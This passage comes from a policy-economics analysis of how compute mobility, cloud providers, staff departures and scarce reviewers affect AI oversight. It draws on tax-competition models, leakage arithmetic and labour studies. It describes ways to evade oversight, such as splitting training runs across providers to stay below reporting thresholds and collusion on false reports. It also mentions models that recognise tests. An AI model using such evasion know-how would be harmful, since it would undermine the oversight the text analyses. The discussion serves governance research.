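If compute can't move, ε is 0 and the overseer stops when another dollar spent on safety work is worth a dollar, which is the efficient point. At ε = 0.5, it stops when another dollar spent is worth two dollars, so it leaves undone all the safety work worth between one and two dollars per dollar spent. At ε = 0.9, the threshold is ten dollars.

For example, suppose a country has 100,000 chips and requires $1,000 of safety work a year for each. Raising the requirement by 1%, to $1,010, costs the country about $1 million. At ε = 0.5, 500 chips leave, and total safety work rises from $100 million to about $100.5 million, so the country gets about $500,000 of additional safety work for its $1 million.

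In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, the districts are identical, so they all set the same tax and no capital moves. Services are still too low, because each district expects capital to leave if it raises its tax alone. If all the districts raised the tax together, capital could not avoid it by moving, and its owners would bear the whole cost. Overseers could likewise be keeping AI standards low because they expect developers to move training runs to avoid stricter ones, even if no developer has ever done so. Records showing that little compute has moved would therefore not settle whether mobility weakens oversight.

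The analogy with AI is loose. In the model, each district is too small to affect the national return on capital, whereas a few countries hold much of the world's AI compute. The total stock of capital is also fixed, while AI developers keep adding chips, and a strict rule may prevent some data centres from being built. Finally, the model measures safety as a sum of money, although one badly run project could matter more than all the others.

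The model's result also depends on the limit on the charge per resident. A district free to raise that charge would stop taxing capital and provide the efficient level of services. Similarly, developers would have less reason to leave if a government paid for AI inspectors and tests out of general taxation, but they would still bear any losses from a refusal.

### When competition for investment does no harm

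Competition between governments can also lead to good standards, as Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab found in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988). In their model, local officials try to raise wages by attracting capital. They choose a tax on capital and a standard for local environmental quality. If the workers in each district are alike and vote by simple majority, they set the tax at zero and the standard at the efficient level.

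When a district doesn't tax capital, driving a factory away costs its residents wages, which is a real cost of cleaner air. Residents who weigh their wages against their air therefore take all the relevant costs and benefits into account. If the district taxes capital, it also loses revenue when the factory leaves. Another district collects that revenue, so the country doesn't lose it, but the first district counts it as a loss and sets its standard too low.

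Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, called such models restrictive because they assume that districts are small, don't try to outmanoeuvre their neighbours, and can charge residents and firms for the services each receives. He thought local standards can work for pollution that stays in one district, such as contaminated drinking water. But when pollution does the same damage wherever it starts, as carbon dioxide does, no district controls the outcome within its own borders, so he concluded that a central authority has to set the standard.

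Oates and Schwab's result may apply to a town deciding how much noise a data centre may make, because the noise affects mainly the town's own residents. An AI overseer is in a different position because a catastrophe would also harm people elsewhere. Suppose it would harm ten equally large countries equally, and a safety measure that costs one of them $1 million would prevent $5 million of expected harm worldwide. That country receives only $500,000 of the benefit, so an overseer who serves its own residents rejects the measure even if no compute can move.

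With ten such countries, an overseer stops requiring more safety work when the value to the world of another dollar of it falls to $10. If compute can also leave with an elasticity of 0.5, the overseer stops at $20. In this example the spillover does more damage than mobility, so making compute harder to move would correct only the smaller problem.

A central standard has a drawback when conditions differ from place to place. *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, a study of US air pollution, compares local regulators, who ignore the harm they send to their neighbours, with central ones, who may impose a uniform rule that ignores local differences. In its model, which is better depends on how steeply the cost of cutting pollution rises. This is a reason to leave AI harms such as bad legal advice to regulators who know the local law. The reason is weaker for a catastrophe that reached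 every country, because there would be few local differences to account for.

There is evidence that regulators respond to one another in the way that worries economists. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, studied how US states enforced federal rules on surface mining and air pollution over 35 years. They found that states reacted to each other's enforcement in the lopsided way the theory predicts, where a state has reason to relax when its competitors are laxer but no similar reason to tighten when they are stricter. Enforcing the same federal laws did not prevent this competition. The finding is about how regulators behave and doesn't show how many mines or power stations would have moved.

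### When strictness in one place raises total risk

When a hazard is shared, a strict overseer has to consider how compute is used after it leaves, which it could ignore if the harm stayed local. Leakage is the share of activity stopped by a strict overseer that reappears under a less strict one. Enough leakage can make a well-meant rule increase risk.

Suppose a rule stops an amount A of AI work, which would have carried a risk of h per unit if the strict overseer had let it continue. The rule removes a risk of Ah. A share L of the work then reappears under a lax overseer, where it is k times as dangerous, which adds a risk of L × A × kh. The change in total risk is

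Ah(kL − 1).

The rule raises total risk when L, the share of the work that moves to the lax overseer, is more than 1/k, where k is how many times as dangerous the work is there. The threshold is a third of the work if it becomes three times as dangerous, and a fifth if it becomes five times as dangerous.

This break-even point is for a rule that does nothing except stop work. Many rules also make the work that stays safer. Let d be the share of all work that the rule stops, and g the fraction by which it reduces the risk of the rest. Taking the original total risk as 1, the risk afterwards is (1 − d)(1 − g) from the work that stays and dLk from the work that has moved. Setting the sum equal to 1 gives a break-even leakage of

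L = [d + g(1 − d)] / (dk).

The last column of the table assumes that the rule stops a fifth of the work and makes the rest 10% safer.

| How much more dangerous the work is under the lax overseer | Break-even leakage if the rule only stops work | Break-even leakage if it also makes the rest 10% safer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | 93% |
| 2 times | 50% | 70% |
| 3 times | 33% | 47% |
| 5 times | 20% | 28% |
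| 10 times | 10% | 14% |

An overseer can therefore tolerate more leakage if most developers stay and comply. If work were three times as dangerous elsewhere, a rule that made the remaining work 25% safer would lower total risk unless more than two thirds of the stopped work moved.

Leakage can also grow as developers find or build capacity elsewhere. If the work is three times as dangerous after it moves, a rule that only stops work would lower total risk when 10% of that work has moved, but raise it once half has.

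Overseers may thus be reluctant to tighten for two reasons. In the tax model, each overseer hesitates because it counts departing compute as a local loss, even though everyone would be better off if all of them tightened. Above the break-even point, even an overseer who cares about the whole world has good reason not to tighten alone, because doing so causes harm until the others follow. Tightening everywhere at once would solve both problems.

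### Moving a workload and moving a data centre

A developer that wants to leave a strict overseer can move a workload, by running the same code on chips somewhere else, or move its capacity, usually by building another data centre. Moving a workload can be very quick, and a small experiment could move in an afternoon. Cloud providers rent chips on demand by the second or the hour, and reserve them for days or months (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*).

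Finding another provider is harder for the largest training runs. The US government's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size needs about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then among the most advanced, for 90 days. They expect any one provider to have few customers with access to that much compute. A team whose project was refused would have to find a seller with tens of thousands of chips to spare, and the seller would notice such a large request.

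A developer's ability to move depends partly on whether it owns or rents its compute. Google and Meta run data centres for their own products. In early 2024, Heim and colleagues described OpenAI as closely tied to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon and Google. Such ties complicate oversight, since Google supplied computing to a company whose models compete with its own. A provider in this position could refuse a dangerous run, but it could also hold back a rival by refusing a safe one, and it is paid for any run it accepts, safe or dangerous.

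A company that owns data centres can't move them when a regulator becomes stricter, but it may not need to, because large providers already have sites in many countries that customers can use remotely. A developer could keep its staff and headquarters where they are and run the training at a site under another regulator. The old data centre could serve chatbot users while the training took place abroad, so counting the chips in each country would not reveal the move.

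New capacity takes longer to arrange, in large part because it needs so much electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 the biggest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. It cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, and lists permits and access to energy among the main obstacles. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI thought a 5-gigawatt data centre could cost $100 billion. An owner who has spent that much will accept a lot of oversight before abandoning the site, but may well build the next one in a different country.

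Leakage is limited in the short run if the strict country is large. Abiri cites a 2025 estimate that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. If the US stopped a fifth of the work on its chips, that work would need twice China's entire capacity. At most half could move there at first, even if every Chinese data centre were empty, though other countries would have some room. If a small country stopped a fifth of its AI work, spare capacity abroad could easily absorb all of it.

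Governments can also restrict where the chips go. When Heim and colleagues wrote, the United States and its allies controlled the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and US export controls kept many of them out of China. These controls were expected to cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025. Abiri doubts that the controls do much lasting good. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, used them through the cloud, and worked harder to develop their own. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used a restricted type of chip to build a model that came close to a leading US one.

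Kryś and colleagues think export controls will stay useful because even efficient developers do better with more chips. Controls on shipping chips can reduce leakage by making it harder to build a large data centre beyond a strict overseer's reach, but they don't stop a foreign customer from renting the same chips over the internet unless the rules also cover renting.

### Training in several places at once

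Developers no longer have to fit a large training run into one building. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Each site can train a copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites then combine what the copies have learnt. This normally requires very fast connections. But Kryś and colleagues report that newer methods reduce the communication needed, often by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet speeds may be enough.

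This makes it easier for a team to find another overseer. Four providers with 15,000 spare chips each might be enough, instead of one with 60,000. The team could also stay below a reporting threshold. If it split a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations equally among four providers, each would handle 0.75 × 10²⁶, below the 10²⁶ at which the 2023 order required a report. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. The providers might detect it from the volume and destination of the data leaving their sites, but they would have to share that information with one another. Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, so that a partial run at full speed is noticeable.

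Spreading a run across borders also exposes it to more overseers, but this may add little protection if each overseer can halt only the chips in its own country. If the overseer of one of four equal sites refused, the run might just take a third longer. It would stop only if the other overseers acted on that refusal too.

Start-ups have gone further and trained models on chips that belong to many owners on several continents, aiming to do without a central coordinator. One such model, INTELLECT-1, combined the work of its machines only once every 38 minutes. If nobody were in charge of such a network, an overseer would have no obvious person to order to stop. That problem is still in the future. These models had around 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and did worse on standard tests than others of the same size. Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the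 largest data centres to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any method that works.

### Do strict rules drive developers abroad?

OpenAI has made this claim repeatedly. Abiri quotes its March 2025 warning to the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" (seeking out the lightest rules) would send AI development to places with little oversight. In a submission to the British government the next month, OpenAI wrote that companies choose where to train models partly based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance. In 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might leave the EU if the rules there were too strict.

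These statements come from a company that would benefit from lighter rules, and the British one was about copyright. OpenAI still does business in the EU, where the European Commission sent it further questions in November 2026. That is some evidence against its threat to leave the market, but not evidence of where it would do its next training run. A developer that wants European customers has to follow European rules on its models wherever it trains them, so moving its compute would not necessarily free it from them.

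Abiri also cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British organisation for start-ups, in which 43% of UK founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation linked such moves to shortages of investment and skilled staff, which are different from strict safety rules. A company can also move its headquarters without moving any compute, and founders who consider moving often stay.

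Heim and colleagues, who want more oversight, also warn that strict rules in one country could push customers, cloud providers and especially the riskiest projects to places with less scrutiny. They have no commercial reason to exaggerate this, but they base the warning on how the cloud business works, not on a count of developers that have moved.

Abiri replies that good regulation need not drive anyone away. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration and inflexible labour law. He also points out that China, which American companies fear losing to, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and that Baidu waited about six months for its chatbot's security assessment. His most favourable examples come from finance, where firms that entered a British scheme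 for testing new products under supervision raised about 15% more money.

Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model is consistent with this reply, because they also considered public services that make businesses more productive, which partly offset the effect of the tax that pays for them. Similarly, a requirement that protected developers' models from theft might drive away little compute, because developers would benefit from complying. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

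His evidence weakens the claim that regulation generally drives companies away, but most of it is about investment or innovation in other industries. Leakage depends on which projects a rule stops. Supervised testing may help the average financial start-up, and clear rules may attract the average AI company, but a team that has just been refused permission for a dangerous training run still looks for somewhere else to do it. Banks that changed charters and ships that changed flags are more direct evidence of what firms do in that position.

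Abiri argues more broadly that governments competing for developers each relax their rules to get ahead, which leaves them all less safe. He calls this mutually assured deregulation. He adds that the lead doesn't last. On one public ranking, the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If a lead disappears within about a year, a government that attracts compute by relaxing its rules gains less than it may expect, though it still gains the data centres and the jobs.

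### Cloud providers as overseers

A team that takes its project to another company usually needs to rent chips. Heim and colleagues therefore propose legally requiring cloud providers to protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what those customers report, and cut off customers who break the rules. These duties would cover only work near the frontier, including work by companies that supply their own compute.

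Providers already have much of the information this requires. They can tell from bills and basic data about the machines how much compute a customer has used, and probably whether it was training a model or running a finished one. They can't tell which data the customer trained on or whether it carried out a safety test without reading the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues reject this as unacceptable. They hope that security features in newer chips will let a customer prove such facts without disclosing anything else, though the technique still needed testing when they wrote.

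A provider with these duties would be a limited overseer, because it could stop a training run but would rely on someone else to judge whether the run was dangerous. Its main value would be in enforcing other overseers' decisions, for example by halting a run that exceeded its approved amount of compute. In the earlier example of five overseers who each approve 10% of unsafe projects, cutting a refused team's chance of review by another overseer from 75% to 25% halves the chance that an unsafe project eventually passes, from 26% to 13%. Providers could help achieve this only if they knew about earlier refusals, because a provider that only checked for an approval would accept one from a lax overseer.

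The proposal is weakest when a provider and a developer are the same company or close partners. Both then gain from fast progress, and Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for them to collude on false reports. They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. Providers also compete for customers, so a strict provider has the same reason to relax as the districts in the tax model.

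To stop customers and providers from moving abroad, Heim and colleagues recommend international standards, perhaps under a body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering. Countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to countries that don't supervise their cloud providers. This would give lax countries a reason to tighten supervision, but it might damage the American chip industry, and it would work only while the countries restricting sales stayed ahead in making chips.

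Governments had adopted little of this by the middle of 2025. The 2023 US order required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, and providers to report foreign customers who trained models above the threshold. It gave providers no power to stop a domestic run, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That July, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on identifying customers and monitoring what they run was too slow to prevent developers from splitting up their training. The two main US measures of 2026, the federal review and the White House accord, rely on developers to submit models voluntarily and hire auditors, so a team that rents chips without joining either would not be reviewed under them.

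## Staff who can leave, and reviewers who can be hired away

A developer can't stop its researchers from resigning, whereas a cloud provider can refuse to rent chips to a team. How a departure affects risk depends on who leaves, where they go and what they know. If a safety researcher quits a careless company in protest, the company may become more careless. An engineer who joins a rival may bring it better safety methods, but also faster ways to train a model.

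### Leaving and complaining

People who think their organisation is getting worse can leave, or they can stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, reprinted in part as Hirschman (1994). He described voice as "fatally weakened" when the customers who care most about quality leave a firm, or the most valuable members leave an organisation.

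Staff can influence an employer by threatening to leave, but only if their departure would harm it. The head of a public school may be glad to lose its most demanding parents if the school keeps its funding. Similarly, a developer may feel little pressure when a few safety researchers leave, since its products still sell. Losing the engineers who build its models would harm it immediately. The threat of leaving therefore gives the most power to the staff a company needs most, and they may want either more caution or less.

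OpenAI's staff made such a threat in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who had clashed with directors over how fast to develop and sell AI and how to limit its harms. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter warning that staff might go to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman (South China Morning Post, *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). He soon returned, and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

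OpenAI's board was acting as the company's overseer when it dismissed an executive, and the episode suggests that a board can't enforce a decision if nearly all the staff oppose it and another employer will take them. It doesn't prove that engineers would leave over a refused training run, because the board hadn't refused a project and the staff complained about the board's competence. If one overseer had judged projects at both OpenAI and Microsoft, staff angry about a refusal would have had less to gain by moving.

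OpenAI's safety researchers had much less success in 2024. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had at the time. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In his last message to colleagues, quoted by Fortune (2024), he said he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

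Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. He thought those who left had given up individually, without coordinating. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and the count is his own estimate. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, and some researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

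Losing that many people could considerably weaken internal criticism. Suppose each safety researcher independently has a 5% chance of noticing a particular fault and speaking up. The chance that at least one does so is 79% with 30 researchers (1 − 0.95³⁰) and 56% with 16. Those who leave might raise the same fault from outside, but they no longer see new projects, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from discussing old ones. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that current and former employees complained that such agreements kept them from speaking up.

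The departures may still have put some pressure on OpenAI. The company set up a new safety and security committee in May, after dissolving the team, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. But it had also lost people who could have told the committee, or any other overseer, what to look for.

A parent can get a child away from a bad school by moving the child to another, but a researcher who leaves a reckless developer would still suffer from a catastrophe it caused. Because leaving offers little protection from this shared hazard, researchers have a reason to stay and complain if they think someone will listen.

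### A protest across rival companies

Instead of leaving or complaining alone, staff can also act together with people at other companies. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for limits on military AI, after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War. The signatories said that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They hoped to prevent this by telling one another their positions.

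In July, a larger group of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that automated AI research could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of that research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* later reported more than 1,200 signatories and noted that they were asking for the ability to slow down, not for a pause.

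Their reasoning resembles Gan's racing model, in which developers rush partly because any developer that waited alone would lose the prize. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that going slower would help but that no actor is willing to stop alone. A researcher might ease this problem by persuading governments to limit every developer, but not by moving from a fast developer to a slower one.

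The letter is weaker evidence of staff disciplining their employers than its length suggests. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing development when CNN asked, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. The letter does not commit anyone to resign or refuse work if governments do nothing.

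The signatories also disagreed among themselves. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. The signatories agreed that some common limit might be needed, but this did not mean they agreed on where to set it. The White House accord two months later set no limit on speed.

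Even so, a letter signed across companies has an advantage over resignation, because the critics keep their jobs and their access to information. John Schulman, who signed as chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, valued the statement for making it generally known that companies may need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Schulman had co-founded OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic. Such protests are probably easier to organise when staff move freely, since people who have worked at several developers know critics at each.

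### Where safety staff end up

If safety researchers can choose their employer, many will choose one that takes safety seriously. Leike and Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Each move may have made sense for the person and for Anthropic, but when everyone chooses this way, safety staff concentrate at developers whose managers already listen to them, leaving few at the others.

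The following figures are invented to illustrate what this sorting might do. Suppose a developer with no safety staff has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and every ten safety staff halve that chance. Two developers have 40 safety staff between them, and their failures are independent.

| Safety staff at the two developers | Chance of failure at each | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
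| 20 and 20 | 5% and 5% | 9.8% |
| 30 and 10 | 2.5% and 10% | 12.3% |
| 40 and none | 1.25% and 20% | 21% |

The first ten people at a developer cut its hazard by 10 percentage points, and the last ten of 40 cut it by only 1.25. Moving staff from a well-staffed developer to a badly staffed one therefore helps more than it harms. The even split is the best possible one here. If h₁ and h₂ are the two hazards, the chance of at least one failure is

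h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂.

Moving ten people doubles one hazard and halves the other, so the product h₁h₂ stays the same however the 40 people are divided. Because the product is fixed, the sum h₁ + h₂ is smallest when the two hazards are equal.

The answer reverses if only the leading developer is dangerous, perhaps because its rival's systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. The chance of failure is 1.25% when all 40 staff work at the leader and rises to 5% if half of them work at the rival.

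Most cases would fall somewhere in between. Suppose that without safety staff, the hazard would be 20% at the leader and 5% at the rival. The best division is 30 staff at the leader and 10 at the rival, which brings both hazards to 2.5%. Sending all 40 to the leader is best only if the rival's hazard starts at 1.25% or less, a sixteenth of the leader's. A rival a few months behind would probably not be that much safer.

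Kokotajlo's figures illustrate what one wave of departures might do under the same invented assumptions. If two developers each have 30 safety staff, the chance of at least one failure is 4.9%. It rises to 7.5% if 14 people move from one developer to the other, and to 8.9% if those 14 stop working on developers' systems altogether. Joining the competitor is thus better than giving up the work, but worse than staying, provided they could have done their jobs if they stayed. Researchers without compute or influence may have done little to reduce their old employer's hazard, in which case almost any move would be an improvement.

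The illustration also leaves out research that helps everyone. Suppose half of the work safety staff do at one developer also helps the other, for example through publications, so that each person counts as half a person there. The chance of at least one failure is then 4.9% with an even split and 6.2% with all 40 at one developer. If all of their work carried over, it would not matter where they worked. The case for spreading out safety staff is therefore strongest for work that outsiders can't do, such as reading a company's test records or objecting to a launch.

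Common oversight would not by itself change where safety staff work. A common overseer could require every developer to have a minimum number of qualified people, but if there were too few to meet that requirement, developers would have to bid them away from one another or stop their projects.

### What people take with them

A researcher who changes jobs takes methods that the old employer may never have written down. Some of these methods make AI systems safer, while others make training faster or cheaper. Data on job moves show quite a lot about how AI skills spread, but almost nothing about the balance between these two kinds of knowledge.

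Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. They counted a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, and recorded a move whenever someone left such a job for another company.

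Li and colleagues found that AI hiring had become more concentrated. The 10% of companies that hired the most took in 73.0% of the people leaving AI jobs in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. Other hiring was even more concentrated, with the top 10%'s share staying near 83%. Past hiring success also helped companies attract AI staff. They estimate that in the United States, a company with ten times as many past AI hires as another would attract about eleven times as many new ones, compared with about nine times for other staff.

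But the leading companies kept changing. Li and colleagues ranked companies by how many people they drew from other well-connected employers, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of companies in the AI core were still in it a year later, compared with 90.5% for other jobs. In Southeast Asia, the figures were 32.0% and 79.8%. An overseer who covered only this year's leading employers would therefore have to update the list often.

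These results apply only loosely to frontier developers. The study covers only companies listed on a stock exchange, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and it ends at about the time ChatGPT appeared. A tenth of companies is a large group, since the US network alone contained 2,255 companies in 2022. A keyword such as "machine learning" also applies both to people who make models safer and to people who make them more powerful, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

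There is better evidence that the skills workers take with them are useful to their next employer. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023, covering over 16,000 US companies. They estimated how a company's output depends on its own labour and capital and on the AI investments of the companies it hired AI workers from. Allowing for workforce size, the gains from those companies' AI investments were two to three times the equivalent gains for older information technology.

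Companies gained little from new hires unless the hires came from employers that had few layers of management and routinely ran rapid experiments. Wang and colleagues think such employers produce generalists who understand how the parts of an AI project fit together. Many frontier developers probably resemble those employers more than they resemble a traditional bank, so people who leave them may spread a good deal of knowledge.

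Wang and colleagues measured productivity, not safety. Safety methods may also spread through job moves, but they depend less on those moves because developers have good reasons to publish safety research and to keep faster training methods secret. If so, an additional job move spreads capability more than safety. The difference would be small for a safety specialist and large for an engineer who had run a company's biggest training runs.

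Faster spread of capability can increase risk even when the newcomer is as careful as everyone else. In the earlier race example, the leader was ahead by 0.3 units of speed and could give up that much for safety. If an engineer took a method worth 0.1 units to the closest rival, the leader could give up only 0.2, a third less. If the engineer took it to a developer far behind, the lead would not change.

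Staff moves can also lower risk. A rival determined to catch up may do so whether or not it hires anyone, and may cause fewer accidents if it employs someone who has already seen a large training run go wrong. A company with poor security may learn from a newcomer how its models could escape. The benefit depends on whether the new employer acts on the advice, which it may be unwilling to do if it hired the person for speed.

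### When leavers start companies

Staff who leave also start new developers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team with Leike, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The next year Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines with Schulman and others. According to Fortune, Murati had often had to settle disputes between OpenAI's safety researchers and its commercial staff.

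Staff also continued to move between established developers. Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI in 2025 and signed the July 2026 letter as chief scientist of Meta AI. Two co-founders of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Few of these later moves were obviously connected with safety, and money may explain many of them. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million each in 2025.

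A new company founded by careful people can still increase risk. In the illustration with 40 safety staff, suppose five people leave each of the two developers to found a third. The original developers then have 15 each and the new one has 10. The founders' safety work halves the new company's hazard, but the company would not have existed without them. If it reaches the frontier and has the same 20% hazard before any safety work, the chance of at least one failure rises from 9.8% to 22%.

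The founders may reply that a careful company can win customers from a less careful one, or show other developers what good practice looks like. Either could happen, but their company would also give teams another overseer to whom they could take a refused project. To lower risk overall, it would have to reduce the hazard from other developers by more than it added, which is hard for a company that must raise billions of dollars and sell products to repay its investors.

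Employers can slow such moves with non-compete agreements, which bar departing staff from working for a rival for a set period. Nearly all of these agreements are unenforceable in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. London-based Google DeepMind has reportedly held some of its British staff to agreements of up to a year and paid them while they waited.

In 1985 Michigan began to allow non-compete agreements, apparently by accident, which made it possible to test their effects. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared inventors there with inventors in states that still refused to enforce such agreements. They reported in 2009 that the change had made Michigan's inventors less likely to switch employers, especially inventors who specialised in narrow technical fields. Many AI researchers are similarly specialised.

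Non-compete agreements also seem to hold back new companies. Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson reported in 2011 that an increase in venture capital led to more new companies in US states that restricted non-competes than in states that enforced them. Neither study is about AI, and a frontier developer needs far more money and compute than most start-ups. California's rule may therefore better explain why people are free to leave OpenAI than how three groups of leavers found the money to compete with it.

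A non-compete is a crude safety measure. It delays a team that wants to repeat a refused training run, but also a critic who wants to join a more careful developer, and it lets an employer treat its safety staff badly with less fear of losing them. The delay matters most for methods that go out of date quickly. If a training method loses half its value to a rival every six months, an employee who must wait a year brings only a quarter of the original value. Knowledge of how to run an honest safety test probably lasts longer.

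A narrower restriction would keep more of the benefits of free movement. An overseer could let staff join any developer, but require them to disclose the earlier refusal if they proposed a refused project again. The new employer's overseer would then know about the refusal, and people who had never worked on the project would face no restriction.

### How far a small number of reviewers can stretch

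Reviewers are so scarce that it matters who employs them. The EU's unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff, and several developers bought tests from the same small company, Irregular. If every developer's overseer needs its own competent team, there may not be enough people.

Pooling reviewers can make better use of their time. Suppose six developers have twelve qualified reviewers in total, and a thorough examination of a new model takes twelve person-weeks. If each developer has two reviewers, an examination takes six weeks. If all twelve examine the same model and the work divides neatly, they can finish in one week. Two models arriving at once would take them two weeks. If all six developers submitted a model at once, the reviewers would need six weeks, no longer than separate teams would take.

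The difference matters most when a developer is in a hurry. If it allows only three weeks for review before a release, its own two reviewers can do half of the examination, while a pooled team could complete full examinations of up to three models at once.

Pooling can also provide a second opinion on each model without adding reviewers. The twelve could form two teams of six that use different methods, and each team would need two weeks for a full examination. If each developer released a model every three months and the releases were evenly spaced, both teams could examine every model.

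The arithmetic overstates the benefits of pooling in some ways. Reviewers who know one company's systems can work faster on them than newcomers, and twelve people rarely finish a job in a sixth of the time that two would take. Developers may also give their own staff access that they would refuse to outsiders. It might be sensible to keep some reviewers inside each company to watch daily work, and pool those who run large tests before a release.

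Even without a central body, reviewers who change employers often can spread methods between developers. A reviewer who has learnt at one developer how models behave when they recognise a test can look for the same behaviour at the next, and five boards that employ such people may end up with similar standards. There would then be less to gain from moving a refused project, but the boards would also be more likely to share a blind spot.

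Letting reviewers move freely between developers is a worse way to assign them to models than pooling them. A pooled team can turn to the most dangerous model as soon as it appears, whereas recruiting someone may take months. Reviewers also choose jobs for the pay, colleagues and working conditions, and a developer that cares little about safety has little reason to outbid the others. In the sorting illustration, another safety researcher is most useful at the developer with the higher hazard, which may be where that researcher least wants to work.

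A reviewer who leaves also cannot pass on everything that a common overseer would know. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law may prevent them from telling a new employer which projects the old one refused, or why. A shared register of refusals would solve that problem whether or not staff moved.

### When companies hire from their regulator

Public bodies have to compete for the same people. The UK's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but far below the offers Meta reportedly made. If each member of a 36-person unit cost $200,000 a year, the money in a single $200 million offer would fund the unit for almost 28 years.

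Very few reviewers will receive such an offer, and public bodies have other attractions, including access to several developers' models and freedom from commercial pressure. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI in its early days. But recruiting a few well-known people is easier than keeping a whole staff, and public AI bodies are too new to provide much evidence about retention.

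Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large sample of published CVs to track moves between US banking regulators and private employers. On balance, regulators gained staff in downturns. They did worse in booms, mainly because more of their staff left for the private sector. An AI regulator could expect to lose the most reviewers when developers were growing fastest, which is also when there would be the most to review.

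Banking regulators became harder to retain over time. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who started working in banking regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. That is a loss of about 4% a year for the first group and 14% for the second. Over three years, the EU's 36 evaluators would lose about 4 people at the lower rate and 13 at the higher one. The best educated regulators tended to leave soonest.

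A 2015 post on Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares two explanations for why regulators leave for jobs at banks. The first, which people often suspect, is that regulators go easy on firms in the hope of a job. If banks do reward leniency this way, fewer regulators should move to banks when enforcement is intense. The second is that banks may hire regulators because they can explain complicated rules. In that case, when enforcement is intense, more people should join regulatory agencies to learn the rules, and more should leave for banks.

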